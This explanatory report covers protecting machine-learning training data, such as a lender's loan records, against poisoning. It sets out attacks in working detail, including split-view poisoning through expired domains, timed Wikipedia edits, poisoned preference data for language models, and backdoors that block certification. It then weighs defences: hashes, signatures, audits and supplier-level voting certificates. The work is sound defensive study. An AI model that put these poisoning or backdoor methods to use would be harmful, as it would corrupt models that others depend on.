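| 3. Comparison | Matches every record with the last accepted version | Which records are new, missing or different | Whether those changes are right |
| 4. Audit | Checks a random sample against the branches' own files | A rough upper limit on the number of false records | Whether a few remain outside the sample |
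| 5. Sign and store | Signs the accepted file and puts it in protected storage | Any later change will show | Anything more about earlier changes |

The lender should compute the hash before cleaning or converting the data, because even one extra space changes the hash. The comparison comes before the audit because it shows the auditors where to look.

### Quarantine

NCSC New Zealand and its partners added a section on quarantine to their guidance in March 2026. They recommend keeping outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, testing it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and moving it to internal systems only once it meets a basic level of security.

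Malware scanning is well established, and it matters because some file formats can run code as soon as a program loads them. Scanning for poisoning is much less reliable. In experiments, outlier filters and text filters both missed most of the carefully made poison.

Quarantine also gives the lender time to receive a warning before training starts. A two-week hold on every delivery would be long enough even for a warning as late as the one Fireworks gave Notion, which came after nine days. The delay matters little for loan data, but it would not help with an intrusion that the broker discovers months later.

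### What a hash and a signature prove

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. If someone changes one borrower's label, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The lender computes the received file's hash and compares it with the value the broker published. The lender should get that value by a separate route, because an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash next to it.

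With a digital signature, the lender needs a separate route only once, to get the broker's public key, which it could collect when it signs the contract. The broker signs each file's hash with the matching private key, and the lender uses the public key to check the signature. *Sentry* (2025), which applies software signing to machine-learning files, describes how the signing system Sigstore adds a public log of signers and signatures. A supplier that monitors such a log can spot a signature that its own staff did not make.

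As with a supplier's attestation, neither check covers earlier changes, so a file that already contained the 50 invented defaulters when the broker signed it would pass both. The March 2026 guidance states this limit, but the May 2025 guidance only implies it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy of the 2025 guidance recommends hashes for detecting changes during storage or transmission.

### Protecting records before publication

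Four measures can help with earlier tampering, and each depends on an assumption that the lender should check.

The most useful check relies on a hash made where the data originates. Suppose each branch signs a hash of every loan record when the loan closes, and the broker passes the signatures on. Records of invented borrowers then have no valid signature, and altered records fail the check. Deleted records go undetected, however, unless the branch also signs something that covers the whole set.

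To build a Merkle tree, the branch hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Inserting, deleting or altering any record changes the root. The broker can prove that one record belongs to a set of 1,000,000 by supplying about 20 hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it.

Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built such a tree for about 9,600 recordings of vehicles, with each recording's label included in its hash. The training program stops if the root does not match. Without this protection, relabelling 48 trucks as cars made a model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. (These figures are hard to reconcile. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so a model that had recognised most of them should have lost about two points of accuracy.)

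Dahme's design computes the root only after the labels and features are finished. The design would detect a label edited later, but a compromised labelling firm, which Dahme counts among the possible attackers, could change the labels first and get a valid root for them. The root has to be computed at the earliest point that the buyer trusts.

Origin hashes work only if the branch's records and key are sound and nobody reformats the records afterwards. Brokers routinely reformat records, so the broker would have to deliver the originals as well, and the lender would have to repeat the cleaning and compare results. Small mistakes in repeating the cleaning cause false alarms. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), a study of changes in a public registry of AI tools, an offline check wrongly reported 34 out of 781 descriptions as out of date because the original program had removed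 surrounding spaces before hashing and the check had not. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a trivial rewording of training text also changes the hash but not the meaning.

The second measure is to hold the signing key separately, so that an intruder in the broker's database cannot sign files. This works only if the key holder checks each file before signing it. If a program signs every file that arrives, the intruder can get altered files signed without having the key. A second employee could instead compare the number of changed records with the number in the change log, and sign only if they match.

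The third is an append-only log, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous one:

hₖ = H(entryₖ, hₖ₋₁).

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. This exposes tampering only if someone outside the broker keeps a copy of a recent hash, because otherwise an intruder could rewrite the entry and recompute the rest. Someone also has to read the log, since an intruder may be using a stolen login.

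Content credentials, the fourth measure, are signed notes about a media file's origin and edits that are attached to the file. They suit photographs better than loan records. Anyone who relies on them must trust the people and software that write the notes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends them but quotes a warning that this metadata alone cannot show whether the content is true.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel Labs prototype, tried on two example pipelines, that combines signed histories, trusted hardware and public logs in one system. NCSC New Zealand and its partners say tools that track every change to a dataset since its creation are still "being developed", so the lender should not expect an ordinary broker to have one.

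### Expired domains behind dataset links

Many image datasets, such as LAION-5B, are only lists of links with captions or labels, because distributing the pictures would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Buyers download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years later.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this delay without breaking into anything. If an owner doesn't renew a domain name, anyone can register it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the buyer see different content at the same address.

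In one study of ten datasets, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. Older datasets had more, but new ones were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images.

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Later documents repeat these findings imprecisely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions only COYO-700M when it cites the $60 figure. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe Carlini and colleagues' work as showing that attackers can steer large language models, but the only model Carlini and colleagues trained matches images with text.

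For that test, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 images with that word in the caption and replaced them with one unrelated picture. The trained model gave the picture the false label in six of the ten cases. A similar attack made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset, and $60 could buy far more than that. But the attacker cannot edit captions, so they need domains whose images already have suitable captions. The researchers set a limit of $1,000 for these domains.

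They also checked whether people still downloaded the old lists. They bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and answered every request with a "not found" error. During the study they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned.

One search for real attacks checked two datasets for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. The only match was a domain that a reseller was using for advertisements. This is reassuring about those two datasets up to about 2022, though the search would miss an attacker who broke into a website without changing its ownership.

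### What hashes stop, and what they throw away

A hash of every image stops split-view poisoning if the maintainer computes it before the attacker takes over the domain. The buyer hashes each downloaded image and discards any whose hash does not match the maintainer's. Carlini and colleagues told all the maintainers about the attack, and six of the ten datasets now publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

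The hash check discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A buyer who used the check would have discarded 62% of the available images, almost all of them probably harmless pictures that a website had resized or compressed again. According to the researchers, LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

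Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash. A buyer could instead reject a changed picture only if its domain has also changed hands, combining the two signs used in the search for real attacks. That would keep most of the 1.8 million changed images but would let through poisoned pictures from a hacked website.

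The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues answered that every large-scale dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, including three released after their paper first appeared. Two older face datasets did have hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

The defence also depends on a trustworthy maintainer, because an intruder who takes over the list can change the addresses, captions and hashes together. The researchers therefore suggest publishing each list in a public log, so that a compromised maintainer cannot secretly give different versions to different buyers.

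### Timed edits before a Wikipedia snapshot

Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia because the site forbids crawling its live pages. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an edit timed for this moment.

English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, at a steady pace and in a fixed order. For most articles, researchers could use past snapshots to predict the time of copying to within about 30 minutes. They made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of edit history to estimate how long a bad edit survives, and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

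From this they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. This is the share of malicious edits that would survive if the attacker made one to every article, though rate limits and bans would prevent an attack on that scale. For a single chosen article, 6.5% is a cautious estimate of the average chance of success, and an attacker could try more than once. The estimates for Wikipedias in 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were higher than the English estimate.

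Hashes do nothing against this attack, because Wikipedia would compute them from a snapshot that already contains the false text. Timing can help in two ways:

- Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would force the attacker to keep an edit alive all day. With an average review time of 2.5 hours, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles.
- Holding the snapshot for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would raise the share of vandalism removed from 50%, for a five-minute delay, to 90%.

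Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre still said the snapshots were taken at known times. A buyer can apply the second fix without Wikipedia's help by waiting a few days and dropping any passage that editors have since reversed.

### What dataset hosts have adopted since

Some hosts now make file checks easy. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes for a dataset on Hugging Face, and a member of the company's team replied that Hugging Face already stores large files under their SHA-256 hashes. A buyer can use these hashes to verify that a download is complete and unchanged.

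The most widely adopted standard is Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind it, reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions and that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML embed them. Version 1.1 can also record which sources and processing steps produced a dataset, file or record, and who was responsible.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) makes hashes optional in a Croissant description, strongly recommends them for datasets with fixed versions, and advises against them for files that are still changing. If the file is a list of links, its hash covers only the list, not the pictures it links to. An intruder at the host might be able to edit the description along with the data, so a buyer should keep its own copy of the hashes.

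Developers still use datasets that consist of links. *Theia* (2026) downloaded 100,000 images from the links in a collection of disaster photographs. Its program rejects partial downloads and error pages disguised as images, then takes another link from the list. These checks would still accept a complete image from a domain's new owner.

The number of lapsed links also tends to grow. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) studied systems that tie other things to domain names. In the Java software library Maven Central, which checks a domain's owner only once, 15% of these ties were out of date after 20 years. For website certificates, which must be renewed, the figure was about 2.7%. A list of image links resembles Maven Central, so its maintainer should recheck the domains regularly, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends.

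### How many records to audit

The lender's file comes with no public list of hashes, so after comparing versions it has to check some records itself. It draws s of the N records at random. If m of the N are false, the chance of drawing at least one is about

1 − (1 − s/N)^m.

If 50 of 1,000,000 records are false, an audit of 10,000 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires auditing about 58,000 records, which would take one person working full time more than two years at five minutes per record.

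If a sample of s records contains no false ones, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/s of the file is false. After an audit of 10,000 records finds no false ones, up to 300 could still remain, six times as many as the intruder needed in the district.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every false record. If the auditor recognises each one with probability r, then s/N in the formula becomes r·s/N:

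| Chance of recognising a false record | Chance that an audit of 10,000 finds one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 58,000 |
| 50% | 22% | 116,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 291,000 |
| 5% | 2% | Impossible: checking the whole file gives 92% |

The chance of detection can be lower than the table shows, because the table assumes that auditors have an independent chance of catching each fabricated record. If the intruder made all 50 records in the same plausible way, an auditor who misses one will probably miss them all. Auditors may also question genuine records. If they do so 1% of the time, an audit of 10,000 records produces 100 false alarms and finds, on average, only 0.5 fabricated records. The lender can avoid most of both errors by checking each loan against the branch's own file instead of judging whether it looks right.

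Choosing where to sample saves far more work than a better auditor does. Each group below contains the same 50 invented defaulters, and the third row assumes that 20,000 records are new since the last accepted version:

| Group sampled | Records in the group | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1,000,000 | 58,000 |
| All defaulters | 50,000 | 2,900 |
| New records | 20,000 | 1,200 |
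| The district | 1,050 | 60 |
| The district's defaulters | 100 | 5 |

The last two rows are misleading if the lender doesn't know which district to suspect. With 1,000 districts of this size, 60 checks in each come to 60,000, slightly more than for the whole file. The lender should save district audits for places where the default rate has moved or where a wrong decision would cost most. Sampling from all defaulters doesn't require knowing which district to suspect, but it would miss invented borrowers who repaid. Sampling new records catches both kinds but relies on the previous version being sound. NCSC New Zealand and its partners similarly warn that model tests become invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data too.

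### Signing and storing the accepted file

When a file passes, the lender signs it with its own key and stores it where nobody can overwrite it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends signing data on arrival, adding a new entry for every revision, and checking it at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the lender should stop the run and audit the database. A rejected file should stay in quarantine because it may be evidence.

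The lender also needs to know which file trained which model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing a record of each training run that includes the datasets' names, versions or hashes, the sampling rules, and the finished model's hash. The lender can then trace a bad delivery to every model that used it.

The May 2025 guidance recommends signatures that can withstand future quantum computers. Dahme warns that someone could save today's signed records and forge new ones once such a computer exists. Choosing a resistant method makes sense when the software offers one, but a stolen signing key is a more immediate danger to the lender.

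### How the two government documents compare

The 2025 document has more technical detail, while the 2026 one is shorter on data and clearer about the limits:

| Recommendation | May 2025 | March 2026 | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Verify data before taking it in | Use dedicated, isolated systems | General security practice |
| Hashes | For stored and transmitted data, and for every linked file | Yes, with a warning about earlier changes | Measurements by Carlini and colleagues for linked files; general practice otherwise |
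| Signatures | Quantum-resistant, on originals and revisions | Yes, without details | Published cryptographic standards |
| Change history | Signed, append-only ledger | Fuller tracking still in development | General security practice |
| Snapshot timing | Random order, or a delay for review | Not covered | Estimates from Wikipedia's edit history |
| Web crawls | Trust content that appears on many sites | Not covered | An untested suggestion |

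The 2025 advice on linked files has the best evidence behind it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells buyers to discard anything that fails a hash check, but does not mention that this could remove more than half of an old dataset.

The guidance goes further than its source on web crawls. Carlini and colleagues wrote that buyers "could" trust an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, and left the details to future work. The guidance says buyers "should" do this. The check may well help, but it would also discard true information that appears on only one site.

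Signatures, ledgers and quarantine need less experimental support because engineers already know from other software how they work. The advice to find bad records by automated testing depends more on poisoning experiments, and the results for such testing are mixed at best. Neither document specifies how many records to audit.

The 2025 guidance advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. The lender can follow that advice for its loan model, but nearly every maker of a large language model depends on such data. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside datasets fully.

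## Training so that one bad supplier cannot decide the result

Some false records will get through even a careful check, so the lender should also train its model in a way that limits the harm they can do. The most useful guarantees come from methods that track which supplier delivered each record.

Suppose the lender buys its 1,000,000 loan records in equal shares from 15 suppliers. An intruder who takes over one supplier controls about 66,667 records, or 6.7% of the total. The other 14 files are clean, although the lender does not know which 14. If the intruder instead controlled the same number of records scattered across all 15 files, the poison rate would be the same, but the lender would be worse off because it might not have any clean files.

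### Learning when some suppliers are bad

In 1993 Kearns and Li studied an adversary who corrupts each record in a single dataset with probability α. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), however much data it receives. At α = 1/15 the limit is about 7%. The limit holds because the adversary can make two different truths produce the same data, and a larger dataset contains proportionally more corrupted records.

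Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this limit disappears if the learner knows which supplier each record came from and fewer than half the suppliers are bad. Let N be the number of suppliers, m the number of records from each, k the number of clean suppliers and α = (N − k)/N the share that are bad. In simplified notation, with high probability,

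excess error ≤ 2·s(km) + 6α·s(m).

The excess error is how much worse the trained model is than the best model of its type. The function s(n) limits how far any such model's error on n honest records is likely to be from its true error, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The first term is what the learner would get from the clean suppliers alone, and the second is added because the learner does not know which suppliers are clean.

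The theorem holds with up to seven bad suppliers out of 15, even if they coordinate and know the learning method. It assumes that the clean suppliers all draw their records from the same population that the model will serve.

The learner works in three steps:

1. For each pair of suppliers, find the candidate model whose error differs most between their two files. That difference is the distance between the suppliers.
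2. Trust a supplier if it is close to at least half of the others.
3. Merge the trusted suppliers' records and train as usual.

Clean suppliers have similar files because they sample the same population. To be trusted, a bad supplier needs a file close to those of seven other suppliers. At most six other suppliers are bad, so at least one of the seven must be clean, and the bad supplier's file is then too similar to a clean one to do much harm. The learner does not need to be given the number of bad suppliers.

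In many common cases, s(n) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is then (1/√k + 3α) times the bound for training on a single supplier known to be clean. This multiplier is 0.47 with one bad supplier, 0.89 with three and 1.75 with seven. If the lender had one supplier it could fully trust, the theorem would justify adding the other 14 only if the lender expected at most three of them to be bad.

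Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that merging the files before applying a robust method does not work. For some problems that a perfect model could solve, however large the files are, there is more than a 1 in 20 chance that the merged learner's error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)), where α is the share of bad suppliers. If three of 15 suppliers are bad, this threshold is about 3%. Even when the files are kept separate, adding suppliers does not necessarily help. If the bad share stays fixed, the error can approach zero only as each supplier delivers more records.

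Two limits matter for the lender. The first step requires a search over every candidate model, and the theorem ignores how much computation this takes. The bound, like the guarantee for the filter TRIM, concerns only average error. If s(n) is about 1/√n, the bound is roughly 0.4 percentage points with one bad supplier, so a model could satisfy it and still be wrong about the whole district.

*On Security and Privacy Implications of Modifying Machine Learning Datasets* (Gao, 2022) shows that learning and certification remain possible under attacks on a single chosen case if the number of tampered records grows more slowly than the dataset. A compromised supplier can break that condition because it can tamper with every record in a delivery of any size.

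### What control of a few suppliers always achieves

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved a result that seems to point the other way. Choose any bad outcome, such as the model misjudging a particular applicant, and let μ be its probability without an attack. An adversary who controls k of m suppliers can raise this probability to

μ^(1 − p·k/m).

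Here m is the number of suppliers, and p, between 0 and 1, measures how far the adversary can depart from the honest data, with p = 1 meaning complete control. The result applies to any learning method. The attack uses only correct labels and does not need to know what other suppliers will deliver later. Its basic idea is to simulate the rest of the training and favour honest-looking records that tend to lead to the bad outcome in the simulation.

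For 15 suppliers and complete control, the formula gives:

| Chance of the bad outcome without an attack | One bad supplier | Three bad suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.018% | 0.063% |

Konstantinov and colleagues say the two results differ because Mahloujifar's suppliers may draw on different populations. That makes learning harder, but the attack also works when the populations are the same. The results are compatible because the attack amplifies an existing chance of failure. In Konstantinov's setting, both the original chance and the amplified one fall towards zero as the files grow.

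An earlier version of the attack paper, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), gives a larger bound that would contradict Konstantinov's theorem. That bound cannot hold in general, because it would imply that an adversary could damage even a learner that ignores its data. The published formula avoids this problem because it keeps a probability of zero at zero.

### Partition-and-vote training

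The theorems above concern a model's overall error. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee for each individual prediction, and their method is simple enough to use:

1. Compute a hash of each record and use it to assign the record to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give a new case to all k models and count their answers as votes.
4. Return the answer with the most votes, and settle ties by a fixed rule.

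Inserting or deleting one record changes one group, and so at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction therefore survives any

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where t is 1 if the tie rule favours the runner-up and 0 otherwise. This number is the prediction's certificate. An altered record counts twice, as one deletion and one insertion, because its new hash may place it in a different group.

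The certificate also applies when the lender trains on data that is already poisoned. If the number of changes is within the certificate's limit, undoing them would not alter the answer, so the lender gets the answer that clean data would have given. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection extends to backdoors whose triggers would not work without poisoned training data.

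A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct, only that limited tampering did not decide it.

### One vote for each supplier

Suppose the lender trains one model for each of its 15 suppliers. On one application, 11 models vote to approve and 4 to refuse. If three of the suppliers behind the approvals are bad, the intruder can change the vote to 8 to 7, and the lender still approves. With a fourth bad supplier, the intruder can make it 7 to 8, and the lender refuses. The certificate is ⌊(11 − 4)/2⌋ = 3 suppliers.

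Those three suppliers delivered 200,000 records, and the certificate holds even if every one of them is false. A certificate counted in records rather than suppliers could not cover that many. If the lender divided the same file into 1,200 groups by hash, each group would have about 56 records from any one supplier, so one intruder could influence every vote. With that many groups, the best median certificate in Levine and Feizi's experiments on general poisoning was 448 records, which would cover less than 1% of that supplier's delivery.

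Record certificates are more useful after an audit. If a random audit shows with 95% confidence that at most 300 invented records remain in the file, a prediction certified against 300 insertions is safe from them with the same confidence.

The supplier certificate holds only if the models share nothing that a supplier can influence. If the lender rescales incomes using the average of all 15 files, one supplier affects every model. Levine and Feizi corrected a similar error in software they had adapted, which normalised images using the whole training set. They also trained with a fixed record order and fixed random choices, so that the same group always produces the same model. The lender also needs a reliable signature on each file, because an intruder who can deliver records under another supplier's name gains another vote.

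The lender can add data it has verified itself to every model's training set. Chen and colleagues, whose six cases describe what an intruder may change, did this in a related method that trains each voting model on a random sample. The added records can make the models more accurate without weakening the certificate, since no supplier can change them. In the same experiments, small samples were often unbalanced, so the models favoured the most common answer in their sample. The researchers corrected this by balancing the classes. With a default rate of 5%, the lender would probably have to do something similar.

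A lender that needs a risk score instead of a yes or no can use the median of the 15 scores. Three bad suppliers can then move the result no further than the fifth-lowest or fifth-highest of the scores that clean data would have produced.

### The cost in accuracy

Each voter learns from only part of the data, so it makes more mistakes. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for general poisoning. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half of all test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

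| Data | Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 objects (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
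| CIFAR-10 objects | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

The method works well on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from very few examples. On CIFAR-10 it loses a great deal of accuracy in exchange for a certificate of nine records, or 0.018% of the data. Adding voters raises the highest possible certificate, which is half their number, but if each voter becomes too inaccurate, the votes spread across classes and the certificates shrink.

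The results are much better when an intruder can change only labels, because all the voters can then learn general features from the complete set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.02% and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. This version suits a lender that trusts its records but not the firm that labels them.

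None of these experiments divided data by supplier. The lender's 15 models would each have 66,667 records with perhaps forty features, so they should lose much less accuracy than the image models did. The district's models would lose more, because each supplier there has only about 67 records. With that few records and a true default rate of 5%, roughly one honest supplier in eight would exceed the lender's 8% cut-off by chance.

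*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition-and-vote by reusing each record in several voters in a controlled way, which can increase the certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean records to get a prediction right, a dataset of N records can withstand at most on the order of N/n tampered ones. If this is true and the voters learn as efficiently as possible, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little left to gain.

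### Better certificates in 2026

The standard certificate assumes that one changed record can flip a voter, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each voter can withstand, then finds the fewest label changes an attacker would need to change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 changed labels with ten voters and 173 with 1,000 voters of the same type. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 voters and 82 with 1,200.

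A single model trained on all the data often did even better. On CIFAR-10, some of its predictions were certified to stay the same even if up to 1,000 labels, 2% of the total, were changed. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether dividing the data helps at all.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. Levine and Feizi's 2020 median of 392 on CIFAR-10 is higher than the newer paper's 219, even though they counted all test images and the newer paper counts only those the model classifies correctly. The newer calculations are also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they cover only changed labels. They offer little against a compromised supplier, because an intruder who controls every label in a file can change as many as they like, so separate voters still make sense in that case.

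*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows that a few voters can guarantee little when the certificate counts single changes. The paper studies networks of linked items, such as borrowers who share an address. When an attacker could change both labels and links, the data was too sparse for more than about ten voters, and almost no predictions had a usable certificate against even one change. The certificates from the lender's 15 voters would be similarly weak if they counted individual records, but they are useful because they count entire suppliers.

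### Votes between language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition-and-vote to language models. Because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it, the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The certificate for a whole answer is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

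A guarantee can cover any change to an answer or only a particular harmful one. Suppose 15 voters choose the next word, and 11 pick "approve", 4 pick "refuse" and none picks "transfer". Four bad suppliers could change the word to "refuse". It would take six to change it to "transfer", which would then have 6 votes against 5 for "approve" and 4 for "refuse". A guarantee against a specific harmful action can therefore hold against more bad suppliers than a guarantee against any change.

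In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of agents using software tools into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The median certificate covered 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the maximum possible with 500 models voting. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, which means that many certified answers must have been wrong.

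Running 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. A version that fine-tuned only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and its median certificate to 163. Running the models in parallel can bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but this requires much more hardware.

The guarantees were weaker for preference training with 20 voters. With nine comparisons changed, plain voting could certify the first token of an answer for only 10–46% of prompts, depending on the model. The vote resisted poisoning better in practice than its certificates guaranteed. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to promote subjects such as Tesla, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% against the vote. The certificates did not cover this much poison, which probably reached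 every voter.

Ghitu and Wicker tested models with up to 4 billion parameters and certified only fine-tuning and preference data. All their voting models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. Dividing the pretraining data as well would mean training many language models from scratch, and no one appears to have published work doing this for a frontier model. For the lender's assistant, one fine-tuned model for each labelling firm is more realistic.

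### When 15 suppliers are not 15 sources

Data brokers buy from one another, so the lender may have fewer independent sources than suppliers. Suppose the suppliers behind five of the 11 approving models all bought their loan records from the same broker. An intruder at that broker could flip all five votes, changing the result from 11 to 4 for approval to 9 to 6 against, even though the certificate covered up to three bad suppliers.

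The lender should therefore group suppliers by origin before training. If it combines those five into one voter and that voter still approves, the result is 7 votes to 4. The certificate then covers only one compromised source, but that source can be the upstream broker. Account numbers that appear in several files are a good sign of shared origin, but suppliers with no account numbers in common may still have the same origin, because one broker can sell different loans to different customers.

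Honest suppliers also differ. One may specialise in mortgages and another in short-term loans with a default rate of 15%. Konstantinov's filter could reject the short-term lender as an outlier, and loosening the filter to keep it would also make it easier for a corrupt supplier to pass. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Qiao that when clean suppliers provide different kinds of cases, a learner can still find a good model for each supplier but cannot reliably find a single model that works for all of them. The voting certificate does not assume that suppliers are similar, but if honest models disagree more often, the voting margins narrow and the certificates protect against less corruption.

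Small groups are the hardest case. If a single supplier provides all 1,000 of the district's records, the other 14 models are trained without any data from the district. When an intruder adds 50 invented defaulters there, the 14 outvote the corrupted model and the attack fails. But they would also outvote that model if its data were accurate and the district's default rate had really risen to 10%, and the lender would make loans it should refuse. Konstantinov's filter has the opposite weakness. It would probably accept a supplier that tampers only with the district's records, because that supplier's data still looks normal overall. The lender can find out which reports are true only by getting a second source for the district or auditing the records against the branches' books.

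### Attacks on the fallback

A lender might send an application to a human reviewer whenever the vote is too close. This prevents an intruder from deciding the result, but it gives them something else to attack.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied this problem with a different kind of certificate in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (also known as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*). Their certifier checks whether small changes to an input, such as to an image's pixels, could change the model's answer. If it cannot rule this out, the system uses a fallback. They added randomly labeled images with a small white square to the training data. The model learned no stable answer for images with the square, so the certifier could not approve them.

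Inserting 1% poisoned data was enough to reduce the share of certified predictions on images with the square. For one digit-recognition network, that share fell from 92.3% to 15.7%, while on ordinary images it stayed above 91%. The largest drop in any experiment was 95 percentage points. The existing backdoor defences that Lorenz and colleagues adapted had little or no effect.

Supplier votes have a similar weakness, which an attacker can exploit without a trigger. Suppose the lender accepts a decision automatically only if three bad suppliers could not change it, which requires a vote of at least 11 to 4. An intruder at one approving supplier can change an 11–4 vote to 10–5. The decision stays the same, but the application now goes to a reviewer.

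If the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and normally reviews 200 of them, the intruder would increase the reviewers' work sixteenfold by pushing the votes on 3,000 others below the limit. Refusing those applications automatically would save the reviewers' time but let the intruder decide who is refused. The lender should plan for a surge in reviews and track how often each supplier's model disagrees with the rest. If one model suddenly casts most of the dissenting votes, the lender has reason to examine that supplier's latest delivery.

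### Caps on each supplier

A cap limits the share of the training data that any one supplier may provide, either by dropping surplus records or by giving all of that supplier's records less weight. It takes much less computation than training 15 models, because the lender still trains only one. If one broker delivered 600,000 records and the others 400,000 in total, the lender could meet a 10% cap by keeping about 44,000 of the broker's records or by giving each of the 600,000 a weight of about 0.074.

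Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, suggest contributor quotas as one way to reduce the share of the data that an attacker can poison. To decide how strict to be, a developer can plant a deliberately easy backdoor in a copy of the data and raise the poison rate to find the threshold at which the model starts to learn it. Realistic backdoors should need more poison. By adjusting ordinary training settings, the researchers raised the threshold by a factor of three to five with a small loss of accuracy.

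Their approach assumes that an attacker must work harder to control more data, for example by creating more accounts, and they exclude attacks on the supply chain. But an intruder at a broker may control hundreds of thousands of records after one break-in. A percentage cap also does little against a rare trigger in a language model, because the attack's success depends mostly on the number of poisoned documents.

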